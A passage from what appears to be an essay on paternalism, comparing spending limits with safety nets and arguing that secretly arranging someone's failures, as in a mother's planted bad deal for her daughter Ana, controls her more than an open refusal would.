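| She invests $40,000 without a safety net | $40,000 | $8,000 | Yes |
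| She agrees to invest only $4,000 | $4,000 | $800 | Yes |
| She invests $40,000, and her mother will repay all but $1,000 | $1,000 | $200 | No |
| She invests $40,000, and her mother will repay everything | $0 | $0 | No |

The $4,000 limit makes Ana's mistake much less expensive but still leaves her with a good reason to be careful, which her mother's promise to repay her does not. So if her mother wants Ana to learn from the investment, she should limit how much Ana invests rather than promise to cover her losses.

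Even with a good limit, Ana may not learn to judge how much she can afford to risk if her mother always names the sum. Learner drivers have the same problem if a parent always decides when the road is too icy to drive on. Ana's mother could ask her to propose the limit, and let her raise it as she gains experience.

A lesson learned with a safety net isn't obviously worse than one learned without it. Nearly everyone has some protection, such as bankruptcy law or a friend with a spare room, and people should take it into account when they choose. People learn the wrong lesson from a safety net mainly when it disappears unexpectedly. If Ana's mother will help her with only one investment, she should say so before Ana signs.

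### Designing someone's failures

A guardian who starts choosing which mistakes are safe may be tempted to arrange some. In Nirje's clubs, the leaders sometimes organised a day at an amusement park and were then "called away", so that the members had to manage alone. Perske put "called away" in quotation marks, so the leaders were presumably pretending.

Now suppose Ana's mother gets a friend to offer Ana a share in a market stall for $500. The lease contains an obvious flaw, and her mother hopes that Ana will miss it, lose the money and read leases carefully from then on. This is cheaper than a café, and nobody has stopped Ana from doing anything, but her mother has chosen what Ana will learn, how she will be tricked and how much she will lose. In one way this controls Ana more than refusing to sign would, because Ana would at least know about a refusal.

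A defender might point out that teachers often do this. In productive failure, for instance, students get problems they will probably fail to solve, but they know that they are in a lesson and that their teacher chose the problems. Ana's mother could ask for the same kind of permission: "Some time this year, may I send you a bad deal to see if you spot it?" If Ana says yes, the test isn't paternalistic, and it can still surprise her because she won't know when to expect it.

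The amusement park is also easier to defend than the stall, because the leaders wanted the members to succeed, whereas Ana's mother needs Ana to fail. The leaders set a challenge, and a member who had a good afternoon learned what they had hoped. Still, instead of pretending, the leaders could have told the members at the gate that they would be on their own until five o'clock.

One could also reply that every guardian designs failures, whether he means to or not. A state that lets 16-year-olds drive by day but not at midnight influences which of them will crash. A mother who agrees to a limit of $4,000 decides how bad Ana's failures can be. This is true, but these limits, like Yudkowsky's background rules, don't pick out a particular failure for a particular person.

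Secretly arranged failures can also make it harder to learn from real ones. If Ana finds out about the stall, she may wonder the next time her business fails whether her mother caused it. She would have to investigate her mother before she could learn anything from the accounts. If her guardian were powerful enough to arrange anything without getting caught, she could never be sure that a failure was her own.
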